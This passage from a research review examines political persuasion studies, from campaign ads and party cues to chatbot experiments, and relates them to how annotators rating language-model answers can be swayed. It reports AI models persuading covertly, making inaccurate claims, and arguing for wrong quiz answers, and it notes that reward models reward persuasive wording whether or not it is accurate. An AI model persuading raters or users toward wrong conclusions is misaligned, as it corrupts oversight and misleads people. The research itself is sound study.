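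The results for votes are less clear. Advertisements seemed to have a smaller effect in battleground states, and their effect fell by 0.9 points with each month of the campaign. Only the monthly decline is statistically significant, and it may be due to chance. With eleven independent estimates, there would be a 43 percent chance of at least one statistically significant result by luck, and advertisements that the researchers showed in several weeks worked about equally well each time. But field experiments also found that persuasion gets harder as an election approaches, and over five months the decline would add up to 4.5 points, several times the average effect.

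The title's claim that effects are "small regardless" is therefore about their absolute size. If the effects on votes average 0.7 points with a standard deviation of 2, most lie between about −3 and 5 points. That range includes the 3-point average from field experiments on ballot measures. The study makes very large effects unlikely, but it doesn't rule out differences as large as the one between ballot measures and general elections. It also covered only one presidential race, so it varied the audience and the message but not the issue.

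Coppock and colleagues show how easily researchers can find differences that aren't real, which may be their study's most useful lesson. They point out that if journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen one advertisement that backfired badly in May, one that worked very well in October, and two others that backfired in October. Theorists could then have explained these results by the content of the advertisements or the stage of the campaign. But with 59 comparisons, about three significant results should appear by chance alone.

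### Persuasion in parallel

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) extends the argument from candidates to policies. His thesis is that when people on opposite sides of an issue receive the same information, their opinions move in the same direction and by about the same amount. On a graph, the opinions of Democrats and Republicans form parallel lines, which may be far apart.

In a draft of the book, Coppock (2021) separates a strong form of the thesis from a weak one. The strong form, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, is easy to refute because a large enough experiment will always show some difference between groups. The weak form is that information never causes backlash, where one group moves toward its conclusion and another moves away. Coppock reports no backlash in any of the book's experiments. A typical message, such as a newspaper opinion piece or a video,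 moved people by about five percentage points, and a third to a half of that remained after ten days.

One of the experiments used a 1,000-word article by Republican senator Rand Paul that argued for a flat income tax. The participants were 518 policy professionals, such as journalists, lawyers and political staff, and 860 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The table shows how much the article raised support for a flat tax, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

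| Participants | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 19 | 9 |
| Policy professionals | 9 | 5 |

All four groups moved toward the article's conclusion, although the estimate for Democratic professionals is not distinguishable from zero. Coppock considers the effects qualitatively similar. Yet among the online workers, Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Online workers, whose usual work is more like an annotator's, also moved about twice as far as professionals from the same party. That gap averages about 7 points across the two parties and is barely statistically significant. The averaging model predicts such a gap if the professionals already had more considerations about tax in mind, though the two samples differ in many other ways.

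Coppock's use of "parallel movement" allows for differences of this kind. The book gives effects of 3 points for one party and 5 for the other as an example of a gap that rarely matters in politics. When the averaging model used Zaller and Feldman's counts of people's remarks, the least politically aware group moved 23 points and the most aware 15, which is nearly the same ratio. The book's finding that more and less educated people respond alike is therefore compatible with the model, but it counts against the much larger differences the model produces if some people hold ten times as many considerations as others.

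In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), five other political scientists discussed the book. One of them, John Sides, asked whether persuasion is still parallel if information moves Democrats two or three times as far as Republicans. He also shared a graph of long-term trends in American opinion, in which the parties had moved together on gay rights and marijuana but apart on many other issues. Another, Andrew Little, saw no great contradiction between such trends and parallel persuasion, because Democrats and Republicans may respond alike to the same information but see different information in everyday life.

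#### Disliking a message and resisting it

Coppock argues that theories of backlash confuse how people feel about a message with whether it changes their minds. People often dislike an argument against their own side and call it weak, but they still move slightly toward it. So when supporters and opponents of a technology rated each other's arguments as poor in the earlier experiments, their ratings didn't show that the arguments had no effect.

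For annotators, however, the rating is what counts. An annotator may mark down an irritating answer even though it has changed their mind about the facts, or mark up an enjoyable one without believing it any more than before. A study of policy opinions doesn't measure these effects on ratings.

#### Groups of people and kinds of issue

The thesis is also about groups of people, while the claim about unfamiliar questions is about issues, so the thesis could be true whether or not people are easier to persuade on unfamiliar questions. Suppose one argument moves both Democrats and Republicans by 3 points on the death penalty, and another moves both by 12 points on carbon nanotubes. Persuasion would be parallel across parties on each issue, but four times as strong on the unfamiliar one.

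### Arguments against a party leader's position

Coppock sets party cues aside because they can push people in opposite directions. But voters in a general election always have a party cue, so it matters whether these cues make arguments less effective. MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) describes an experiment on this by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand. In September 2021, they surveyed more than 5,000 people about 24 policy issues. All had voted for their own party's candidate in 2020, either Donald Trump or Joe Biden.

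Before giving their opinion on each issue, participants saw their party leader's position, an argument against it, both, or neither. In one argument, Trump voters read that the CIA had conceded that harsh interrogation rarely produced reliable intelligence. Some of these voters also learned that Trump supported waterboarding.

The leader's position affected opinions, but people moved toward the argument by a similar amount whether or not they had just read that their leader disagreed with it. This held across a wide range of issues and for different kinds of cue. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalyzed the data independently and reached the same result.

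This limits how much weight a party cue can have in the averaging model. In the earlier example, an opposing cue worth twenty considerations reduced the effect of a favorable message from 16.7 points to 7. The experiment should have detected a reduction that large if it happened on most issues. A cue worth four considerations would reduce the effect only to 15, and a cue worth two would not reduce it at all, because the cue also lowers opinion and so leaves the message more room to raise it. A party leader's position therefore seems to carry about as much weight as a few considerations.

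The result makes it harder to attribute minimal effects to the party label alone. But a sentence about a leader's position is a mild cue compared with an election campaign. MIT Sloan notes that party leaders' positions usually come with supporting arguments from partisan media, which the experiment left out. Some participants must also have known their leader's position already, so they learned nothing new from the cue. Stressing how divided the parties are might have produced a different result, as polarized endorsements did in the experiments on oil drilling and the DREAM Act.

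#### Cue effects on different issues

The effects of cues from party elites vary widely by issue. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, combined data from earlier research with a new experiment on 34 American policy issues. The choice of issue alone plausibly accounted for variation one-third to two-thirds as large as the variation between published studies, which also differ in their participants, wording and methods.

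This is strong evidence against assuming that influence is the same on every issue, although it concerns party cues rather than arguments. Guisinger and Saunders (2016) had already argued that experiments on a single issue hide such differences. They argued that a cue's effect on foreign policy opinion depends on how opinion is distributed before people receive it. If nearly all Republicans already agree with their leaders, a Republican cue can move few of them.

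Issue importance and policy information also seem to affect how much people rely on party cues. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking*, a panel study, found that party cues moved people less on issues they considered important, mainly when the cue went against the party's usual ideology. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) tested whether people rely less on cues when they think harder or know more about the policy. According to the NOMIS Foundation, only policy information made a significant difference, and its effect varied by issue. If annotators behave the same way, background material on the question would help them more than an instruction to think carefully.

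Many cue experiments may also exaggerate the effect of party cues. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) used 70 real news articles instead of texts written for the experiment, and found that the party cues in them mostly had modest effects. Real articles tend to contain more information about the policy, and their cues tend to be less obvious.

### Candidates whom voters know less well

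Two other studies come closer to testing prior knowledge, because they compare candidates who all have a party label but differ in how well voters know them.

In *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, Broockman and Kalla (2023) give two reasons why campaigns might fail. Voters may be so loyal to their party that they dismiss new information. Or they may respond in a roughly Bayesian way, weighing new evidence against what they already believe, so one more fact about a familiar candidate changes little. The 2020 presidential election offered a way to distinguish these explanations because voters knew more about Trump, the sitting president, than about Biden.

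In four survey experiments with 113,742 participants and 291 messages, Broockman and Kalla found that information was more persuasive when it concerned candidates voters knew less about. The averaging model predicts this result. If a voter has forty considerations about Trump and ten about Biden, a message that adds two considerations moves the voter 5 percent of the way toward its position if it is about Trump, and 17 percent if it is about Biden. Party loyalty alone does not predict the difference, because a loyal partisan should dismiss unwelcome information about either candidate.

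The comparison holds the election, the date and the party labels constant, which no comparison between primaries and general elections can do. However, it does not separate prior knowledge from pretreatment. Voters knew more about Trump partly because they had heard more messages about him, so a new message was more likely to repeat something familiar. With 291 messages, the result can't depend on a few phrases that happened to work, but the main contrast is still between two candidates who differed in many ways besides how well voters knew them.

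Evidence from actual elections points in the same direction. In 2022, John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw published a study of television advertising in American elections from 2000 to 2018. According to The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work*, they found small effects everywhere, but significantly larger ones below the top of the ticket, such as in elections to the House of Representatives. Party labels can't explain the difference, because House and presidential candidates have the same ones. Voters usually know much less about House candidates, but they also hear less about them from either side, so the effects of prior knowledge and competing messages are again hard to separate. This evidence is also less secure than a randomized experiment because campaigns choose where to advertise.

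Vavreck worked on both this study and the 2016 experiments, and their findings are compatible. The experiments measured the effect of one more advertisement in a presidential race. The later study compared presidential races with less prominent ones, and most of the difference in advertising's effect was between those two groups.

### Why both sets of results can be right

The experiments on elderly care and international trade compared only two issues, so ordinary variation between issues could easily be mistaken for an effect of familiarity. Suppose the effect of a good argument varies from issue to issue with a standard deviation of 3 points, for reasons unrelated to familiarity. Comparing one obscure issue with one familiar one would then typically show a gap of about 4 points, even if familiarity made no difference. With eight issues of each kind, the standard error from this variation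 falls to 1.5 points, so a true difference of 3 points would be just large enough to detect.

Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. If researchers split an experiment into two equal halves, the standard error of the difference between the halves is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect. The 2016 advertising experiments were too small to distinguish the average effect on votes from zero, so they had little chance of detecting a difference that large between groups. Their estimate of how much more independents moved than Republicans has an interval from about −3 to 5 points.

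#### Forced attention

Survey experiments also remove one of the main differences between issues, whether people pay attention at all. In the advertising experiments, 92 to 95 percent of people who watched a campaign advertisement later said they had seen one.

Suppose an argument about building permits moves its readers by 10 points and an argument about abortion moves its readers by 4. If a tenth of the public reads the first and half reads the second, the average effects across the public are 1 point and 2 points. A survey experiment, which shows everyone the argument, would find a larger effect for building permits, while a field experiment would find a larger effect for abortion, even though people's openness to argument is the same in both experiments. The survey results are a better guide to annotators, who are paid to read the answer.

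#### Opinions near the end of the scale

The same change in opinion can look large on one issue and small on another because opinion scales have ends. In an earlier draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) imagines a progressive who rates a border wall at 2 on a scale from 1 to 100. An argument that made this person like the wall even less could lower the rating by only one point. Such scales can therefore hide a backlash among the strongest opponents, which is a reason for some caution about the weak form of the thesis.

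Measuring persuasion in percentage points can also create apparent differences between issues. If an argument adds 0.2 to the score in the logistic function that reward models use, support rises from 50 to 55 percent on an evenly split issue, but only from 95 to 95.9 percent on one where most people already agree. The argument seems more than five times as effective on the divided issue, although the score changes by the same amount on both. If people who have never considered a question split about evenly on it, unfamiliar questions will tend to show larger effects than lopsided familiar ones for this reason alone.

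A reward model largely undoes this distortion, because its training converts annotators' choices back into scores. Persuasive wording that raises an answer's chance of being chosen from 95 to 95.9 percent adds 0.2 points to its score, the same as wording that raises the chance from 50 to 55 percent. A company that looked only at the percentages could easily miss the first change, but its language model would be rewarded equally for both.

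#### Which issues researchers choose

Researchers generally test arguments on issues where they think an argument could work. They have little reason to study a question on which nearly everyone agrees, or one for which they can't think of a good case. Their studies therefore leave out many issues where effects would be close to zero, so the measured effects look more alike than they would across a random selection of issues.

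The studies also include few unfamiliar issues. The experiments in *Persuasion in Parallel* cover subjects such as gun control, immigration, the minimum wage, free trade and capital punishment. The 24 issues that Tappin, Berinsky and Rand used included affirmative action, the death penalty, foreign aid and tariffs on Chinese goods. Americans had been hearing about most of these for years. The results therefore show that persuasion is similar across familiar issues, but they provide little evidence about issues that people are considering for the first time.

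## Chatbots arguing about candidates, a ballot measure and policies

Researchers have recently had chatbots argue about politics with tens of thousands of people. Issues are easier to compare in these experiments than in campaign experiments, because one language model can argue for a candidate, against a ballot measure or about hundreds of policies under almost the same instructions. A difference in persuasion between two issues is then less likely to come from a difference between two campaigns.

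### Three national elections and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which people discussed candidates or a ballot measure with a chatbot. In late summer 2024, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100 and wrote about the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them. A chatbot then argued for a randomly chosen candidate in three rounds of messages. The researchers ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections. They also had 501 people discuss a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs with a chatbot.

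Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports that Trump supporters moved almost 4 points toward Harris after talking to the chatbot on her side, and Harris supporters moved a little over 2 points toward Trump after talking to the one on his. It also reports that opinion on the psychedelics measure moved by roughly 10 to 14 points. This shift is several times larger than those in the presidential race, as we would expect if people are easier to persuade on unfamiliar questions. But ratings of the Canadian and Polish candidates also moved by about 10 points, and those were contests between parties too.

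The figures aren't quite comparable, because they describe different groups of people. The range for psychedelics seems to leave out the measure's strong supporters, who moved least. The averaging model offers a common scale. Let f be the share of the distance that a message moves someone toward its own side, which is m/(n + m) in the model. If one chatbot pulls toward 100 and the other toward 0, a person who starts at y ends at y + f(100 − y) or at y − fy. The gap between them is

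[y + f(100 − y)] − [y − fy] = 100f

The starting point cancels out, so a 10-point gap between the two groups means each chatbot moved people a tenth of the way toward its side. This removes most of the distortion from strong partisans, who have almost no room to move toward their own candidate.

The table applies this to Lin and colleagues' results. For people with strong views on the ballot measure, Lin and colleagues compared the opposing chatbot with a control chatbot, so the share depends slightly on where those people started. Strong opponents began below 20 and strong supporters above 80. The Canadian and Polish rows cover only people who talked to the standard version of the chatbot.

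| Contest | Participants | Comparison | Difference in points | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | Opposing chatbots | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 3% |
| Canadian election | 766 | Opposing chatbots | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 10% |
| Polish president | 523 | Opposing chatbots | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 10% |
| Measure, moderate views | 193 | Opposing chatbots | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) | 23% |
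| Measure, strong opponents | 99 | Chatbot in favor and control | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) | 15 to 19% |
| Measure, strong supporters | 209 | Chatbot against and control | 5.6 (2.3 to 8.9) | 6 to 7% |

Across the three groups, weighted by size, people moved an average of about 14 or 15 percent of the way on the ballot measure. That is five times the figure for the American presidential election, but only about one and a half times the figure for the Canadian and Polish elections. The gap of 4 or 5 percentage points between the ballot measure and those two elections is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

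In the model, these shares imply that Americans' existing views of Harris and Trump weighed about 34 times as much as what the chatbot told them. The ratio was about 9 in Canada and Poland and about 6 for the ballot measure. Zaller and Feldman's counts of people's remarks differed only twofold between the least and most politically aware, so the number of reasons that come to mind is unlikely to fully explain these ratios. Some of people's reasons for their views of Trump must also count for much more than one argument from a chatbot.

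On the ballot measure, people with moderate views moved 23 percent of the way, while strong supporters moved only 6 or 7 percent. Strong opponents seemed to move more than strong supporters, but that difference is too uncertain to rely on. An extreme rating also doesn't imply knowledge, since someone can firmly oppose psychedelics without having read anything about them.

#### Opinions about other drugs

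Lin and colleagues also asked related questions after the conversations. Among people with moderate views, the gap between the two chatbots' effects was 22.7 points on the ballot measure itself and 16.1 on legalizing psychedelics generally. The gap was 8.9 points on legalizing drugs overall, 5.3 on synthetic drugs and 2.6 on cannabis. Only the cannabis figure is indistinguishable from zero.

This is roughly what we would expect if people already had many more considerations about cannabis than about psychedelics. But the chatbots were arguing about psychedelics, so effects on other drugs should have been smaller anyway, and the difference between cannabis and synthetic drugs could be chance. The experiment is fairly good evidence that opinion on one unfamiliar question can change a lot while opinion on a related question barely changes, but it can't show that an equally long argument about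 cannabis would have failed.

### Why the American candidates were different

Voters had a party to follow in all three national elections, so the presence of a party cue can't explain why people moved three times as far in Canada and Poland as in the United States. In their replies to *Nature*'s reviewers, published with the review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Americans had already seen a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris. The American election was between two parties, while Canada and Poland have several. And the American chatbot had conflicting instructions, since it had to win over the other candidate's supporters while discouraging them from voting.

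The number of parties looks like the weakest of these. Lin and colleagues asked Poles how they would vote in the first round, which had many candidates, and in a runoff between the top two. In the first round, the chatbots raised their candidates' share of the vote by 9.5 and 6.3 points compared with the opposing chatbot. Poles were no harder to persuade about the runoff, where the effects were 11.4 and 13.3 points. But voters who preferred a third candidate may have been especially open to argument about the runoff, and the United States has few such voters.

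The conflicting instructions and the subject of the conversation could both have mattered. Half the Americans discussed a candidate's personal qualities, such as integrity or competence, while everyone in Canada and Poland discussed a policy. The regression for the American experiment implies a gap of about 3.8 points for policy conversations and about 2 for personality conversations. The fairer comparison is therefore between 3.8 points in the United States and 10 in Canada and Poland, and most of the difference remains unexplained.

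Prior exposure therefore remains a plausible explanation for much of the rest. It agrees with Broockman and Kalla's 2020 finding that information about Biden moved voters more than information about Trump. It also fits the candidates, since Mark Carney had entered Canadian party politics only months before the election, and Karol Nawrocki, a historian, had not held elected office before he ran for president of Poland. But their opponents were well known, and no one randomly assigned voters to know more or less about a candidate. Americans may also be more loyal to their parties, and Lin and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

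#### What the chatbots said

The Canadian and Polish experiments included a version of the chatbot that was told not to use facts or evidence. Its effect was 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland, compared with 10.0 and 9.9 for the version without that restriction. Facts and evidence thus seem to have produced more than half of the persuasion.

The instructions ruled out rationality, counterevidence and critical thinking as well as facts. One of the journal's reviewers objected to this and called the prompt "extremely lobotomizing". Lin and colleagues replied with an example in which the chatbot compares the economy to a garden and Carney to a skilled gardener. The experiment therefore shows that substantive argument works better than metaphors and encouragement, but not how much of the difference comes from facts and how much from reasoning.

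Prior exposure would matter if persuasion comes mostly from information people haven't heard before, because a chatbot has less to add about a man who has been in the news for decades. Persuasion without facts, such as a garden metaphor, should work about equally well for a famous politician and an obscure one. A useful experiment would compare the standard and no-facts chatbots on a well-known and a little-known candidate, with the same voters. If prior exposure explains the small American effects, most of the difference between the candidates should disappear with the no-facts chatbot.

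The arguments could persuade without being accurate. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In the American experiment, the less accurate pro-Trump chatbot was no more persuasive than the pro-Harris one. Lin and colleagues found no association between accuracy and persuasiveness, though they didn't vary accuracy at random.

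### Hundreds of policies

Four contests are too few to tell whether familiarity matters in general. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covers 707 political statements, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain and 19 language models. Each participant rated a statement before and after a conversation in which the model argued for a set position. The researchers compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

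The study was designed to compare models and methods of persuasion, so its main results average over the statements. Conversation worked better than a written message, which is closer to what an annotator usually sees. With GPT-4o, the advantage was 2.9 points, or 41 percent, which implies effects of about 7 points for the written message and 10 for the conversation. With GPT-4.5, the effects were about 7 and 10.5 points.

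When the researchers combined the most effective training and instructions, they estimated an effect of 16 points on average and 26 among people who initially disagreed. The effect may have been larger among opponents only because they had further to move, not because they were especially open to persuasion. For example, if an argument moves everyone a third of the way toward 100, someone who starts at 52 gains 16 points and someone who starts at 22 gains 26.

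The same arithmetic affects comparisons between issues. People who have never thought about a question often start near the middle of the scale, so they have less room to move toward an argument's position than a committed opponent has. The argument can move them a larger share of the available distance but fewer points. In that case, comparing points alone will make people look less persuadable on unfamiliar questions than they are, unless researchers compare people who start in similar places.

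#### How much policies differ

An August 2026 study of disclosure chose 60 of the 707 statements, on which the earlier effects had ranged from 10.1 to 21.3 points. The true differences between these policies are probably smaller than this twofold range suggests, because some of the highest and lowest figures are probably due to chance. The original study had about 91,000 conversations, or roughly 130 for each statement. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average for one statement could easily be off by 4 points in either direction, before allowing for error in the control group.

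An unusually large effect may reflect better arguments for a policy or lower initial support, so it isn't a sign that the policy was unfamiliar. To test properly whether people are easier to persuade on unfamiliar policies, researchers would need to ask them beforehand how much they had heard about each one, then compare the effects at similar levels of initial support. With 707 policies, ordinary variation between issues would no longer be the problem it was in the comparison of elderly care with trade.

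In an American experiment described in Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work*, 1,601 people read AI-written arguments about policies that most people rarely discuss, such as paying college athletes, importing drugs, geoengineering and the liability of social media platforms. Support for the policies moved by nearly 10 points, compared with about 7 for written messages in Britain. The difference is in the direction the claim predicts, but the countries, texts and methods all differed, so a gap of 3 points is only weak evidence for it.

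In that experiment, telling participants that an AI or a human expert had written the text hardly changed how much it persuaded them, whatever they already knew about the subject. This result doesn't show whether the argument itself worked equally well on informed and uninformed people.

#### Where familiarity made a difference

The November 2025 experiment on AI summaries in search results measured familiarity directly, and the summaries had more influence on people who knew less about the topic. The evidence from elections is less direct. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reported that people less informed about politics were the most persuadable in Lin and colleagues' experiments. But in Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues analyzed interest and involvement in politics, among other personal characteristics, and included no test of political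 knowledge. They found that the effects were consistently smaller among people more involved in politics, though still significant.

Involved people probably know more, but they also tend to have stronger loyalties. The analysis was also exploratory. Trust in AI was the most important predictor of how far Canadians moved, while in Poland it was age. If people who trust AI also follow politics less closely, some of the apparent effect of involvement could be due to trust.

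Lin and colleagues let participants discuss the issue that mattered most to them, expecting this to make the chatbots more persuasive. They later acknowledged that it may have had the opposite effect, since people may already be saturated with information about that issue. Randomly assigning each person either their most important issue or one they had hardly considered would test the claim much more directly than any comparison between countries.

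#### How much the persuader matters

Differences between persuaders can be as large as differences between issues. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, telling a model to supply many facts produced an effect of nearly 11 points, compared with about 8 for simply telling it to be persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

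*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with world championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament in 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand and could win £1,000. It was also nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations to charity. The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much information it could supply quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

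The experts could choose issues on which people might be easier to persuade, but this wasn't enough for them to beat the AI. Topics may still matter, because the AI argued about the same ones, but the result suggests that having more information can outweigh being able to choose the subject.

Under the averaging model, familiarity should also matter less when a persuader says more. In the original example, a message with two considerations moved someone with four existing ones seven times as far as someone with forty. If a conversation supplies twenty considerations instead, the two people move 20/24 and 20/60 of the way toward its position, or 83 and 33 percent, so the less informed person moves only two and a half times as far. The real figures would be lower, because nobody fully absorbs twenty reasons in a few minutes. Still, a chatbot that talks at length should be better than a leaflet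 at moving people who already know a lot, which may partly explain why these experiments find sizable effects on familiar policies.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a pooled persuasive effect of about 3.5 percentage points. Models explicitly instructed to argue for a side had a large and significant effect. Models that discussed the subject without such instructions had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out an effect as large as the smallest they had decided in advance would matter.

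### Conspiracy beliefs

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with a chatbot durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The chatbot asked for the person's own reasons and answered them with evidence. Many believers have spent years reading about the subject and care about it deeply, so they should be among the hardest people to persuade if a great deal of prior thought makes people hard to persuade. *Human-AI dialogue research*, by the same three researchers, lists several follow-ups, including one in which the conversations still reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a human.

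*Just the Facts* (2026) examines why these conversations work. The researchers compared the standard chatbot with several modified ones:

- A chatbot with no instruction to persuade, which could still offer relevant facts and counterarguments, reduced belief by 11.6 points.
- When the researchers told people openly that the AI would try to persuade them, belief fell by 9.1 points.
- A chatbot that kept its answers short used 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, and its effect was not credibly different from the standard one.
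- A chatbot that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument was clearly less effective than all the others.

The comparisons are not precise enough to rule out modest differences. Open disclosure, for example, could have reduced the effect by up to 6 points or increased it by up to 2. But evidence clearly mattered, which matches the results from Canada and Poland.

The chatbot succeeded without being instructed to persuade, which seems to conflict with *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, where only explicit argument worked. This may be because a conspiracy theory makes specific claims that the evidence contradicts, so relevant facts mostly point one way. A general conversation about politics can include facts for both sides, and the averaging model predicts little net change in opinion when those facts are balanced.

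Lin and colleagues say the effects on conspiracy beliefs are similar in size to their own results for Canada, Poland and psychedelics, and an order of magnitude larger than their results for the American presidency. Their tables show a smaller gap with the presidency. When opposing chatbots in the two countries are compared, the effect in Canada is roughly three or four times as large as in the United States. Even so, entrenched conspiracy beliefs moved much further than preferences between the two American presidential candidates.

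#### Entrenched but rarely challenged

Part of the explanation is that believers start far from the chatbot's position. Suppose someone holds ten considerations averaging 80 in favor of a conspiracy theory and takes in two that count entirely against it, scoring 0. Their belief falls by 13.3 points, to 66.7. Someone whose ten considerations average 50 would fall by only 8.3 points after taking in the same two. Both prior opinions carry equal weight, but the believer moves further because they started further from the chatbot's position.

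Another part of the explanation is probably that believers know one side much better than the other. They may have read dozens of articles about what supposedly happened to a building or an airplane without ever seeing a detailed answer to the point they find most convincing. Voters in a general election usually know a lot and have also heard the counterarguments.

This is evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that people resist arguments on subjects they have thought about for a long time. It fits better with the idea that people resist because they have already heard the opposing case. But *Just the Facts* does not measure how many rebuttals people had seen before. A stricter test would ask believers which counterarguments they already knew, then randomly give them either familiar or unfamiliar ones. The researchers' work on conspiracy theories that are still unfolding could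 also help, because comparing new and old theories would separate the effect of long commitment from that of mere disagreement.

Factual beliefs may also be easier to change than political preferences. Evidence about how a building collapsed can directly contradict a conspiracy theory, but a voter who sees evidence about inflation must still decide how much inflation matters. An annotator checking a technical answer is more like the conspiracy believer than the voter, because the question is factual, though the annotator may have no prior opinion to correct.

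#### Changes in confidence

An argument can also make people less sure of a view without moving them to the other side. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, participants discussed housing, immigration and economic policy with a model that tried to either strengthen or weaken their opinions. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and the study found no sign that they could increase it.

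A person who has become less certain should be easier to persuade the next time. If the weight of their prior opinion falls from ten considerations to six, a later message worth two considerations moves them a quarter of the way toward its position instead of a sixth. No one has tested this prediction in these experiments, but the result does show that measuring only someone's position can miss a change in how firmly they hold it.

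### Eight weeks of covert argument

In nearly all these experiments, people agreed to take part in a study and then had to pay attention to one subject for several minutes. Nature Asia (2025) says participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. But the researchers report telling participants in the American experiment that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. That could have made people less wary, although the small effect of open disclosure in *Just the Facts* suggests that a warning would not have changed much.

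A bigger difference between a study and ordinary life is how much attention people give the chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it to assess whether chatbots would help a campaign. If a conversation moves its participants by 10 points but only one voter in fifty agrees to have it, the effect across the electorate is 0.2 points. Ethan Porter, a political scientist quoted by Smithsonian magazine, expects it will be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots at all outside experiments.

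Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much the setting matters by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups, all of which used a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

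| Kind of persuasion | Effect in standard deviations | Effect on a yes-or-no question, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect on the first measure and about twenty times on the second. Because the groups were random, they should have had the same prior knowledge, party loyalties and previous exposure to arguments about the policy, so none of those can explain the difference. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the largest contrast between issues was about eight to one, between the presidency and psychedelics among people with moderate views on psychedelics.

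The setting can therefore matter at least as much as the issue. This also helps explain why the campaign experiments and the chatbot experiments got different results, since people in the field may hardly encounter an argument. Comparing a field experiment on a familiar issue with a survey experiment on an unfamiliar one will make familiarity seem much more important than it is.

However, the experiment changed several conditions at once. The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, and many people may seldom have asked a chatbot about economic policy. The average effect would be about 1 point if the covert chatbot reached only one person in twenty and persuaded them as well as the open conversation did, or if it reached everyone but was only a twentieth as persuasive. The average effect therefore doesn't measure how persuasive the argument was to people who read it. The open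 conversation also came after the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the striking results from studies have not carried over to the real world at all. That is a little too strong. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments raised real money, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behavior as well as opinions, although in both cases the researchers had arranged the conversation.

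A company that pays annotators also secures their attention, so the result for the open conversation is the more relevant of the two, at least as far as attention goes. It probably overestimates the effect on annotators, because a single written answer can't respond to the reader's doubts, and written messages in Britain had only about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The 21-point result also comes from just one economic policy. Repeating the experiment on a subject participants had never heard of would show whether unfamiliarity makes people easier to persuade when they are already attentive.

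## People judging answers they cannot easily check

Most of the chatbot experiments asked about candidates and policies, where no answer is correct, so they can show how far people moved but not whether they moved in the wrong direction. Annotators often rate answers that are right or wrong, and being easy to persuade does no harm when the more persuasive answer is right. Experiments on factual questions can show whether persuasion led people to right or wrong answers by counting correct judgments. But few experiments have tried the same persuasion on both familiar and unfamiliar material, which is necessary to test whether people are easier to persuade on unfamiliar questions.

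### A quiz with helpful and misleading partners

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, rewarded 888 people for correct answers in a quiz of ten questions with two options each. 180 people worked alone, and the rest chatted during the quiz with either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. The researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its input might not be helpful, and they were not allowed to search the web.

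| Partner | Correct answers when steered right | Correct answers when steered wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
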